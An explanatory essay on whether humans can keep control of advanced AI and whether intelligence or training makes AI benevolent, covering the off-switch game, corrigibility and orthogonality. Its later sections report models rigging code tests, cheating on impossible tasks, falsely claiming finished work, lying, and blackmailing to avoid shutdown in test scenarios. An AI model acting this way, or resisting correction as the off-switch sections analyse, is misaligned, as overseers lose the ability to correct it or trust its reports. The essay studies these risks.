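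The guardrail, however, is only as good as the robot's predictions. Engineers can fix the rule that nobody should come to harm, but the robot has to recognise people and harm through a world model that it learned from data. If it fails to predict that smoke will reach a child upstairs, the guardrail will not block the plan. A machine that searches for the plan with the lowest cost is also likely to find plans whose cost it has underestimated. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that LeCun's paper leaves this problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write a hard-wired cost that would make a machine reliably care about people. LeCun compares the work to the gradual refinement that made jet engines safe. The comparison is fair for kitchen robots but weaker for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

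Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposes limiting what people build. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes very advanced systems that mostly specialise in one field, such as medicine or clean energy, and have limited autonomy. Elsewhere, Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as AI designed to stay controllable, aligned and in the service of humanity. His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He reports that it solved 85% of them, while the best doctors solved about 20%. These are the company's own figures, and they are evidence that a specialised system can beat experts at a bounded task. They are weaker evidence about control, because a system that suggests a diagnosis has little opportunity to escape it.

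Suleyman is unusually frank about the difficulty. He distinguishes containment (securing and controlling an AI) from alignment (making it "care" enough about people not to harm them). Because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, he writes, people would have to contain and align it constantly and forever, and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee safety.

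Suleyman's own proposal reduces the problem by avoiding the most dangerous kind of system, much as Drexler's collection of services does. It can't stop others from building that kind of system, and he concedes that less safe versions of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He calls for companies and governments to coordinate. If they don't, someone else could lose control of their systems even if Microsoft kept control of all of its own.

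### The comparison with states and firms

Superior ability does not always defeat control, since people already direct institutions that are more capable than any individual. No single person could design an airliner or run a national health service, yet shareholders can replace the board of an aircraft manufacturer and voters can remove a government. Politicians also manage advisers who know far more than they do. LeCun has compared designing objectives for AI to writing laws for people and companies, which societies have done for centuries.

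The comparison refutes the claim that a less capable party can never control a more capable one. It also suggests how control might work. Owners and voters set budgets, demand accounts, encourage competition and dismiss people who fail, all without checking every decision. These methods resemble the audits and limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

But states and firms consist of people, who can refuse orders. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the plotters needed soldiers to storm the Russian parliament building, and members of the elite units refused. Employees can leak documents or go on strike, and most share ordinary moral feelings with people outside the organisation. An organisation made of AI agents would lack this internal check unless its designers managed to recreate it.

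States and firms also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people leverage that AI might gradually take away even without a revolt. States and firms are also slower than AI. A company takes months to hire and train a thousand staff, while someone with enough computers can start a thousand copies of a program in minutes.

Another difference is who does the controlling. Courts, regulators, newspapers and rival firms, rather than individual customers, restrain large corporations, and these organisations also have more than individual abilities. The equivalent for AI would be AI systems keeping each other in check on people's behalf. That may well work, but only if the systems doing the checking don't share the faults of those they check or cooperate with them.

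In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield explain why employers can control workers with contracts that leave almost everything out. A contract to carry boxes across a room doesn't mention the vase in the way, but a human worker walks round it because law and custom supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has only that reward to guide it. Today's language models learn a good deal of custom from human writing, so the contrast is less stark than it was in 2018, though a model that knows a custom may not follow it.

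The historical record is also mixed. The East India Company, a trading firm that its shareholders and Parliament supposedly controlled, conquered much of India with a private army that once outnumbered Britain's own. Parliament took away its last governing powers in 1858, about a century after its conquests began. Many populations have lived for generations under governments they could not remove. On this evidence, people often control powerful organisations, sometimes lose control of them and sometimes regain it after great harm.

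### The off-switch game

The comparison with states and firms assumes that control comes from outside. Hinton's argument implies that a machine with a fixed goal normally has a reason to resist being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether a machine could have its own reason to let people stop it. They proposed that it should aim at what a person wants while remaining uncertain what that is.

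The machine in their model has three options. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to allow it or press the switch. Suppose that the machine thinks the action has a probability of 0.8 of being worth +10 to the person and a probability of 0.2 of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6.

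If the person never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Deferring to her is therefore worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The machine does better by letting her control the switch, because it learns something from her decision. More generally, if U is the value of the action, the gain from deferring to a faultless person is the average of max(U, 0) minus either the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

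Now suppose that the person errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−10) × *e* = 8 − 10*e*.

This exceeds 6 only when *e* is below 0.2, which is also the machine's chance of being wrong if it acts. When the stakes are equal on both sides, a machine that leans towards acting defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it does. The table shows what happens as the machine becomes more confident.

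| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring beats acting if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 20% of the time |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | never |

A machine that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring to a perfect person, and does worse by deferring to one who ever errs. Higher stakes can make an uncertain machine more willing to defer. If it gives the action a 0.99 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.01 chance of being worth −500, acting is worth 4.9, and deferring is better as long as the person errs less than about 34% of the time. A machine that gives enough weight to rare disasters would therefore defer even to quite fallible supervisors.

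The game is a counterexample to the idea that every goal-directed agent has a reason to resist being switched off. But the same reasoning explains why the machine might stop deferring. As it learns more about what people want, it becomes less uncertain, and as it becomes more capable, people's judgement becomes worse relative to its own. It also defers because the person's decision gives it information, not because she has authority over it. If it could learn everything her decision would tell it by asking questions, it could then disable the switch and, by its own estimate, lose nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this the problem of "fully updated deference".

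The model also assumes that the machine's ultimate aim is to give the person what she wants. A machine with a different aim, such as a high test score, would learn nothing useful from her decision and would have no reason to wait for it. Control therefore depends on someone having already achieved a form of alignment. Today's language models aren't built with explicit probabilities about human wishes, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

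Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed how easily a machine can lose its reason to defer to a person. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a setting named by the Berkeley group, a machine learns a person's goals while helping her. Carey constructed cases in which programmers make a mistake in specifying the goals she might have. Suppose they leave out her real goal, which rates an action at −10, and every goal on the machine's list rates it at +10. The machine is then certain that the action is good, so it interprets her attempt to stop it as an error and goes ahead. It might therefore ignore an off switch when its designers have made a mistake, which is when the switch matters most. Carey argued for systems whose obedience depends on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on all of the machine's assumptions about human values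 being correct.

### Corrigibility

Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the concept in *Corrigibility* (2015). By their definition, a corrigible system must tolerate or assist its own shutdown and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair or report any broken safety mechanisms, and make sure that any new system it creates is corrigible too.

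It is surprisingly hard to write down a goal that produces all of this. Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing a job and 0 if someone presses its off button. It has a reason to block the button. If the programmers award 15 points for being switched off, it has a reason to frighten people into pressing the button. In an approach known as utility indifference, they could adjust the points so that the machine expects the same score either way. It then has no reason to block the button or to get people to press it, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. The machine won't repair a loose wire, or give an off button to a helper program it builds, if doing so takes any effort.

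Soares and colleagues examined several proposals of this kind, found that none met all their requirements and left the problem open. Their result applies to machines that maximise a precisely defined score, and real language models may be easier to correct because they don't pursue any single score so consistently. The requirement about new systems still matters, because even an AI that accepts correction perfectly will keep people in control permanently only if the systems it helps to build accept correction too.

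### Achievable and permanent control

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their thesis to the foreseeable future and write "We do not know" about what comes after it. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. They hold that people can stay in control for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and since September 2026 they have said more openly that this depends on investment.

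Suleyman writes about permanent human control, but mostly to demand it. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, the Project Syndicate version of his essay, he says the technology "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". He can't be confidently predicting this, since he admits he knows of no reassuring answer about safety. But a reader who takes "humanist superintelligence" to mean a machine that is controllable by definition may forget to ask whether anyone can build it.

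LeCun comes closest to claiming that humans will always control AI. He and Zador wrote that robots would remain under human command even in the worst case, and he describes hard-wired guardrails as impossible for the machine to get around. But his claim covers only systems that are built to his design and have guardrails that work as intended, and his comparison with jet engines implies that early versions will have faults.

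The off-switch game supports an even narrower conclusion, because its guarantee holds only while the machine remains uncertain about what the person wants and the person's judgement remains good enough. Some researchers try to prove that permanent control is impossible, but even if their proofs fail, none of the arguments for permanent control establishes it.

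## The view that greater intelligence brings moral goodness

People may hope that a superintelligence will be morally better than humans, even if nobody can be sure of controlling it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later became known for the opposite view, accepted part of this idea in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the full claim, "Superintelligence is Benevolence", among the usual objections to worrying about AI.

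Human history offers some support for this view. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, while much of the German population did. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts under a 1933 law, so their departure is poor evidence that intelligence gave them moral insight. Armstrong's *Arguing orthogonality published form* (2013) lists counterexamples, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist who ran lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army. Even a strong correlation between intelligence and moral goodness in humans would be weak evidence about machines, because humans already share most of their desires.

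### The five steps

To get from great intelligence to guaranteed good treatment of people, the argument needs five steps.

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will find them.
3. Knowing them will give it a motive to act on them.
4. That motive will outweigh its other motives.
5. What morality requires will be good for humans.

The conclusion requires every step to hold. The table describes a superintelligence for which four steps hold as far as they can and one fails.

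| Step that fails | What the AI might be like |
|---|---|
| There are moral truths | It has nothing to discover, so its intelligence gives it no reason to prefer human welfare to any other goal. |
| It finds them | It tries to do what is right and makes a terrible mistake. |
| They motivate it | It writes excellent books on ethics and ignores them. |
| The motive wins | It treats harm to people as a reason to stop, but not as a strong enough one. |
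| Morality favours humans | It does exactly what it ought to do, at our expense. |

If any step fails, the AI might still be kind for some other reason, but its kindness is no longer guaranteed. If, as an illustration, each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. Inevitable benevolence requires each step to be certain and to hold for every superintelligence that anyone builds.

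### Moral truths and how an AI might find them

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone approved of it. Anti-realists reject this view, some because they think moral claims express attitudes or depend on a culture's rules. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism and about 26% towards anti-realism. That is a good reason to take realism seriously, though it is still far from certain.

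If people can learn moral truths, a superintelligence should have advantages in learning them. It could read everything written on ethics, notice contradictions that people miss and follow an argument for much longer than a person can. Some moral sceptics hold that nobody can know moral truths even if they exist, but this position plays only a minor role in current debates.

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more empirical reason, based partly on studies of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Dung reports Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally important features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Railton presents this as something that might normally happen and does not claim that every possible superintelligence would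 be moral.

Ethics differs from the fields in which machines improve fastest. A wrong theory in physics eventually produces a failed prediction, and a proof checker rejects an invalid proof, but it isn't clear what event would expose a false moral theory. An AI that started with strange moral assumptions might make them more consistent without correcting them. Critics of inevitable benevolence nevertheless tend to grant that greater intelligence would bring moral knowledge. Dung is willing to suppose that a superintelligence would be the best in the world at saying what one ought to do, but he questions whether it would care.

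### From moral judgement to action

A woman might conclude that eating meat is wrong but feel no inclination to stop. Motivational internalists say that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, so either she has at least a slight urge to stop or she doesn't really believe that eating meat is wrong. Externalists say that she can believe it and not care, because the motivation comes from a separate desire to be good. In the same survey, 41% of metaethicists leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. The five-step argument requires both realism and something close to internalism, so it probably has less support among philosophers than the separate figures suggest.

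The dispute goes back to Immanuel Kant and David Hume. David Chalmers applied it to superintelligence in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) cites for the contrast. On the Kantian view, a more rational being sees more clearly what morality requires and is more strongly moved to do it, so greater intelligence could bring better values. On the Humean view, beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A superintelligence with no desire to be moral could learn all of ethics without changing how it acts, and its developers would have to give it good values separately. Alan Gewirth argued, along broadly Kantian lines, that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or be inconsistent.

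Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, has described how the case for a necessarily moral superintelligence would go if the Kantian side were right: moral truths exist, a superintelligence would know them, and knowing them would motivate it. Dung accepts the most demanding form of internalism for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. He says internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what will happen inside a machine. An internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow it. She would only say that the professor isn't making a genuine moral judgement when he calls killing "wrong". She could say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so internalism doesn't rule out that outcome.

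Dung's reply means that a defender cannot establish this step through a choice of definition. If moral knowledge includes the motivation to act, intelligence no longer guarantees moral knowledge, because an AI might master every argument in ethics and still lack that motivation. A superintelligence may well have moral knowledge if this requires only correct answers, but it could have those answers without being motivated to act on them.

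Other desires can outweigh a real moral motive. People often do what they believe is wrong because they want something else more, and many internalists accept that this can happen. The blog post *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that Bostrom's answer to his critics relies on the possibility of an AI whose final goals are stable and overwhelming. A slight preference for honesty would have little effect on how such an AI acts. The abstract of *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* describes another possibility, in which conflicts between an AI's goals leave it unable to act. That might keep people safe from the AI, but it would not make the AI benevolent.

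### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the best-known argument against any automatic connection between intelligence and goodness. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

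Bostrom makes a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple machine might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong goes further, saying the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need, say, twenty years each time it checked its goal. He argues instead that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal outside these exceptions.

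The thesis fits Hume's theory of motivation well, but Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. Moral beliefs might motivate a mind, but a stronger desire might override them. A mind might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or engineers might build a powerful planning system so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered the man irrational. Bostrom replies that he could still be a superb planner, and so could an AI that lacked whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truth.

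*The domain of orthogonality*, an online reply to Bostrom, objects that if moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, a large part of his graph of intelligence and goals must be empty. This follows only if every very intelligent agent understands those truths, which Bostrom denies. The objection therefore needs an argument that no agent could plan brilliantly without understanding them.

Armstrong sets moral realism aside and asks what else a person must believe to reject the orthogonality thesis. If all superintelligences end up with the same morality, then a team trying to build one for an immoral purpose would always fail, even if it knew about this tendency and used every available trick to prevent it. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible must also think that nobody could build an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions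 about the results of different actions. This is because an engineer could combine an oracle with a simpler program that always picks the action leading to the most paperclips, and the two together would be such a maximiser. A believer in moral convergence could answer that the oracle would refuse to help, but would then have to explain why only minds with good intentions can predict accurately.

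These arguments concern whether a superintelligence could have indifferent or cruel goals, not how likely it is to have them. If it could, then great intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom's thesis would still be true if 99 out of every 100 ways of building a superintelligence produced a benevolent one. He says the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice.

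People often use the same name for a stronger claim, that greater intelligence doesn't make good goals more likely in the systems people will actually build. If this is true, the five-step argument fails even as a rough guide to what to expect. Armstrong comes close to this claim when he argues that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on the goals of machines people could build. He offers this as a weaker thesis because he grants that his arguments don't prove that people could build a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal. But his weaker thesis is still about which goals such machines could have, and he expects developers to aim at a narrow range of them. Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the claim about possibility but, if correct, would refute the claim about likelihood.

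Dung finds some evidence for the stronger claim in reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to maximise almost any score, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because this collected points. They became skilled at something other than playing the game properly, as their designers wanted, but they could do very little else. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire the full range of a superintelligence's abilities regardless of which reward it was trained on.

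### Two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual argument for AI risk is invalid because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say the first premise refers to general intelligence, like a human's but greater, while the second refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but deny that it applies to general intelligence, the kind people fear.

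Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program resembles the soldier because, however well it plays, it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win more often by seizing electricity supplies or bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that thought should be incapable of thinking that some things matter more than chess. They argue that humans can reflect on their goals and change them, so a mind with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too.

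Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal does not provide a motive to change it. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might understand that people consider this goal worthless. But adopting a better goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason not to change. In his summary of the article, Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer came to support the other side, his present team would be more likely to lose, so he too has a reason to keep his goal.

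But humans do sometimes revise even their deepest aims, and defenders of orthogonality need to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't. Dung suggests that the human equivalent of a machine's final goal is a basic drive, such as the drive to eat, which people don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause. His better suggestion is that training may fix an AI's final goals by a process separate from its reasoning, with no close human parallel. A machine's goals could then be independent of its reasoning, even if people's are not.

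Müller and Cannon have found a real weakness in arguments that treat a superintelligence as a bigger chess program. This doesn't show that a superintelligence would be good, and they don't claim that it does. They warn that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they mention that Chalmers grants that a superintelligence with only instrumental intelligence is possible. They also say they may be wrong and that the stakes justify further investigation.

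### Petersen on learning a final goal

The philosopher Steve Petersen looks for a route to goodness that doesn't start from moral facts that can motivate. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) begins with how much an instruction such as "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open. It doesn't settle whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count even though they can't hold paper, or whether anything counts as a paperclip if there is no paper left and no people to use it. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn its final goal.

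A machine that learns its final goal needs a standard for correcting it, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the machine can adjust its beliefs and aims until they cohere, without treating any of them as beyond question. He thinks people do something similar, as when Dickens's Scrooge comes to value warmth over money. Coherence also requires an agent to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy itself, no sharp line separates a future self from a descendant, or one agent's aims from another's. Petersen extends this reasoning back to the people who built the machine and the people who influenced them. He suggests that a machine trying to fit all these goals together is already reasoning ethically.

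The backward step is the hardest to accept. An agent has reason to want its successors to share its goals, because they will then bring about more of what it wants now, but it has no such reason to serve its predecessors. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family farm can understand their purpose completely and still become a dentist without being incoherent. Coherence alone doesn't make anyone good either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

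Petersen also concedes that his argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to need no learning, such as making as many objects as possible with an exact alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and says that, if he is right, this should affect how much money people spend on AI safety. His argument for a moral superintelligence is one of the most careful, but his estimate implies that intelligence alone probably won't be enough to make an AI ethical.

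### Loosemore on an AI that knows it can be wrong

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argues that many stories about well-meaning AI going wrong contradict themselves. In the example that gave his paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* its title, people tell a superintelligent machine to make everyone happy, and it decides to forcibly connect them all to a supply of dopamine, a brain chemical that the story treats as happiness itself. Pinker complained that such a machine would have to be both brilliant and stupid, and Loosemore adds an argument about error.

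Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong and that its programmers can make mistakes. If they protested that they never meant anything like the dopamine drip, it would have overwhelming evidence of such a mistake. To go ahead, it would have to treat its own conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. A machine that ignored evidence this way would presumably have done so throughout its development, and so could never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous. He thinks a superintelligence would more probably notice the contradiction in its design and recommend a new one. He insists that this argument doesn't rely on human values or morality.

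Whether the argument works depends on the machine's goal. If the machine wants to do what its programmers meant, Loosemore is right, because their protest shows that it is failing by its own standard. But if training has left it wanting high dopamine levels, it can agree that the programmers made a mistake and that its own reasoning sometimes fails, check its calculations again, and conclude without contradiction that the drip will raise dopamine. Such a machine would have had no trouble learning, since it takes evidence about the world as seriously as any other machine does. The protest is good evidence about what the programmers want, but the machine isn't trying to achieve that.

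Loosemore also argues that engineers could easily make the machine check its plans with them and put this check ahead of efficiency. Perhaps they could, but people would then be safe because of the engineers, not because of the machine's intelligence. One reader of Loosemore's essay objected that the dopamine drip is only an illustration. Engineers can guard against any particular failure they have imagined, but there may be many they haven't.

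### Musk and the truth-seeking AI

The most widely heard version of this hope doesn't depend on morality. In a Fox News interview in April 2023, Elon Musk said he wanted to build an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible and try to understand the universe. He thought this might be the best path to safety, because such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans, who are an interesting part of the universe. That year he founded xAI, with the stated aim of understanding the universe. Musk has often warned about the dangers of AI, and he presented this approach as promising without claiming that all intelligent machines would spare humans.

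His argument replaces goodness with curiosity. It doesn't depend on moral truths, but it works only if someone gives the AI a lasting interest in the truth, which the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect from intelligence alone. People must also be more interesting alive and free than in any other condition. Scientists find laboratory mice extremely interesting, but they keep them in cages and experiment on them. Virologists have kept smallpox in two secure laboratories for decades, partly for research, without concern for the virus's welfare. An AI that wanted to understand humanity might be satisfied with a few thousand people under observation, or with detailed recordings. It might also decide that it would learn more about the universe by using the Earth's electricity for telescopes and computers. Curiosity could save humanity from extinction under some conditions, but it would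 protect people much less reliably than concern for what happens to them.

### If morality does not favour humans

If an AI discovered the true morality and always followed it, whether people benefited would depend on the content of that morality. If it requires the greatest total well-being, and if computers could one day run minds that are far happier than ours on the same energy, an AI might conclude that it should gradually replace us. If it gives animals nearly the same weight as people, an AI might use force to end the killing of tens of billions of farm animals a year. A morality built on individual rights would protect people much better, because it would forbid killing anyone to make others happier. Moral realism alone doesn't settle which of these moralities is true.

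Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might reach that conclusion. They don't wish to advocate this position, but they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone, for instance if people simply stopped having children. They suggest that if extinction were the most ethical outcome, we probably shouldn't call it a risk. Dung similarly writes that humans arguably shouldn't resist an extinction that was morally best.

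Someone could accept that morality might justify an AI in ending humanity and still reject the prediction that advanced AI will inevitably be benevolent. Benevolence here means treating people well, and an AI that ended humanity for good moral reasons would not be doing that. Many people would also refuse to accept the AI's conclusion, as parents do when told that their child's death would serve the greater good. An AI that said morality required humans to give way might be right, mistaken, or lying to gain resources such as electricity, and people less intelligent than the AI would have great trouble telling which.

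## The view that training makes AI benevolent by default

Someone can deny that intelligence leads to goodness and still expect AI to treat people well because of how developers train it. Today's language models learn from human writing, which is full of judgements about good and bad conduct, and developers then reward them for behaving like decent assistants. If a model misbehaves in tests, developers can retrain it. On this view, AI is benevolent by default much as new cars are roadworthy. Some have faults, but manufacturers know how to build cars and usually find them in time.

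In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the researcher John Wentworth gave the idea only about a 10% chance of working. Language models have since made many people more hopeful. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

### Human concepts and a selected character

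The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an early case for this view in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) argues in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that this is far too low. Despite its title, much of Belrose and Pope's essay is about values. They argue that developers can do things to an AI that no parent or government can do to a person, such as read every number in its network, test it in thousands of invented situations and directly adjust whatever produced a bad answer. They also argue that human values are fairly simple and appear everywhere in human writing, so a model should learn them early in training, before it is capable enough to deceive anyone.

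Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay from April 2026, explains how a model could absorb values by predicting text. To predict what someone will write after breaking a promise, a model needs to represent what a promise is and why breaking one calls for an apology or an excuse, but it doesn't have to believe in keeping promises. Later training makes some of the conduct the model has learned to imitate much more likely than the rest. At Anthropic, this training includes a written constitution for its Claude models. *Grown from us*, a short piece inspired by conversations at Anthropic, describes the two stages as learning the "space of voices" and then choosing a region within it. Its author admits to being less optimistic than the piece.

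Some evidence supports the first half of this account. The Cosmos essay cites a March 2026 comparison of models before and after their later training, which tested how well each version predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where people reward and punish each other for earlier moves, the versions without later training predicted better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. Learning from text therefore seems to capture how people treat each other, including how they take revenge. The essay accepts that models inherit the whole moral range of humanity.

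Models' grasp of human values is a real advance. As *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) points out, ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer what they meant and preferred, and now people do it every day. But Pinker's distinction between thinking and wanting applies here too. Suppose people press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer pleases them, and training rewards the model for each press. The aims "please the person" and "get the button pressed" lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so the rewards don't favour the first. The model's behaviour would differ between the two aims only once it found a way to get the button pressed without pleasing anyone.

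Byrnes also objected that being able to read every number in a network is of limited use if nobody knows what the numbers mean. He asked whether everyone could agree to disown Belrose and Pope's argument if developers came to train powerful AI very differently from the language models of 2023. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which adds a source of behaviour besides human writing but doesn't remove what models learned from that writing.

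### The record so far

By early 2025 that shift had begun to worry Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that the first models with heavy reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often rigged the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about his concerns, but by January 2026 he thought it had turned out to be too gloomy.

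Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. Anthropic gives an auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, and a third model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the Claude models from May 2025, and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Anthropic also wrote training material against "agentic misalignment", a category of misconduct that includes the blackmail. Leike reports that its rate has been essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

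Leike calls this measure very imperfect, though the best available. His employer, Anthropic, makes the Claude models and ran the audits. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike thinks this effect is small, because when Anthropic removed training data that made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, the model became less suspicious and better behaved. He doesn't vouch for other companies' models. The near-zero rate for blackmail is good evidence that developers can correct a fault they know about, but weaker evidence about faults they haven't thought to test for.

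Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, draws a stronger conclusion in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He argues that models behave badly mainly when they think someone wants them to. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader used inside information after its colleagues told it that everyone was counting on it. He compares this to a subordinate guessing what the boss wants but won't ask for. He cites a finding that clear instructions to commit the misconduct raised its rate to nearly 100%, while clear instructions against it lowered the rate to nearly 0%. He also notes that models' written reasoning is mostly honest and has never shown them plotting to take over the world.

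Readers answered with counterexamples. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it invented them instead of admitting that it couldn't read the file. Another cited the system card for Opus 4.5, the report on the model's abilities and faults that Anthropic published at its release. Anthropic had given Opus 4.5 programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly. It cheated on 35% of them, even when the instructions told it to say if a task was infeasible and not to write code just to pass the tests. Under Garriga-Alonso's account, the rate should have been near zero, because the instructions were clear.

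Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, describes similar behaviour in everyday work. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and its successor often left parts of large tasks undone, claimed to have finished, and wrote reports that misled even the AI reviewers he had set to check their work. If a human colleague did this, he would consider them pathologically dishonest. He suspects that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed at work that is hard to grade, and he doesn't think they have coherent hidden goals. His evidence is personal experience with unusually difficult tasks, and he gives no rates. He gave developers about a 70% chance of greatly reducing the problem within a year, but expected it to persist on tasks that even experts struggle to check.

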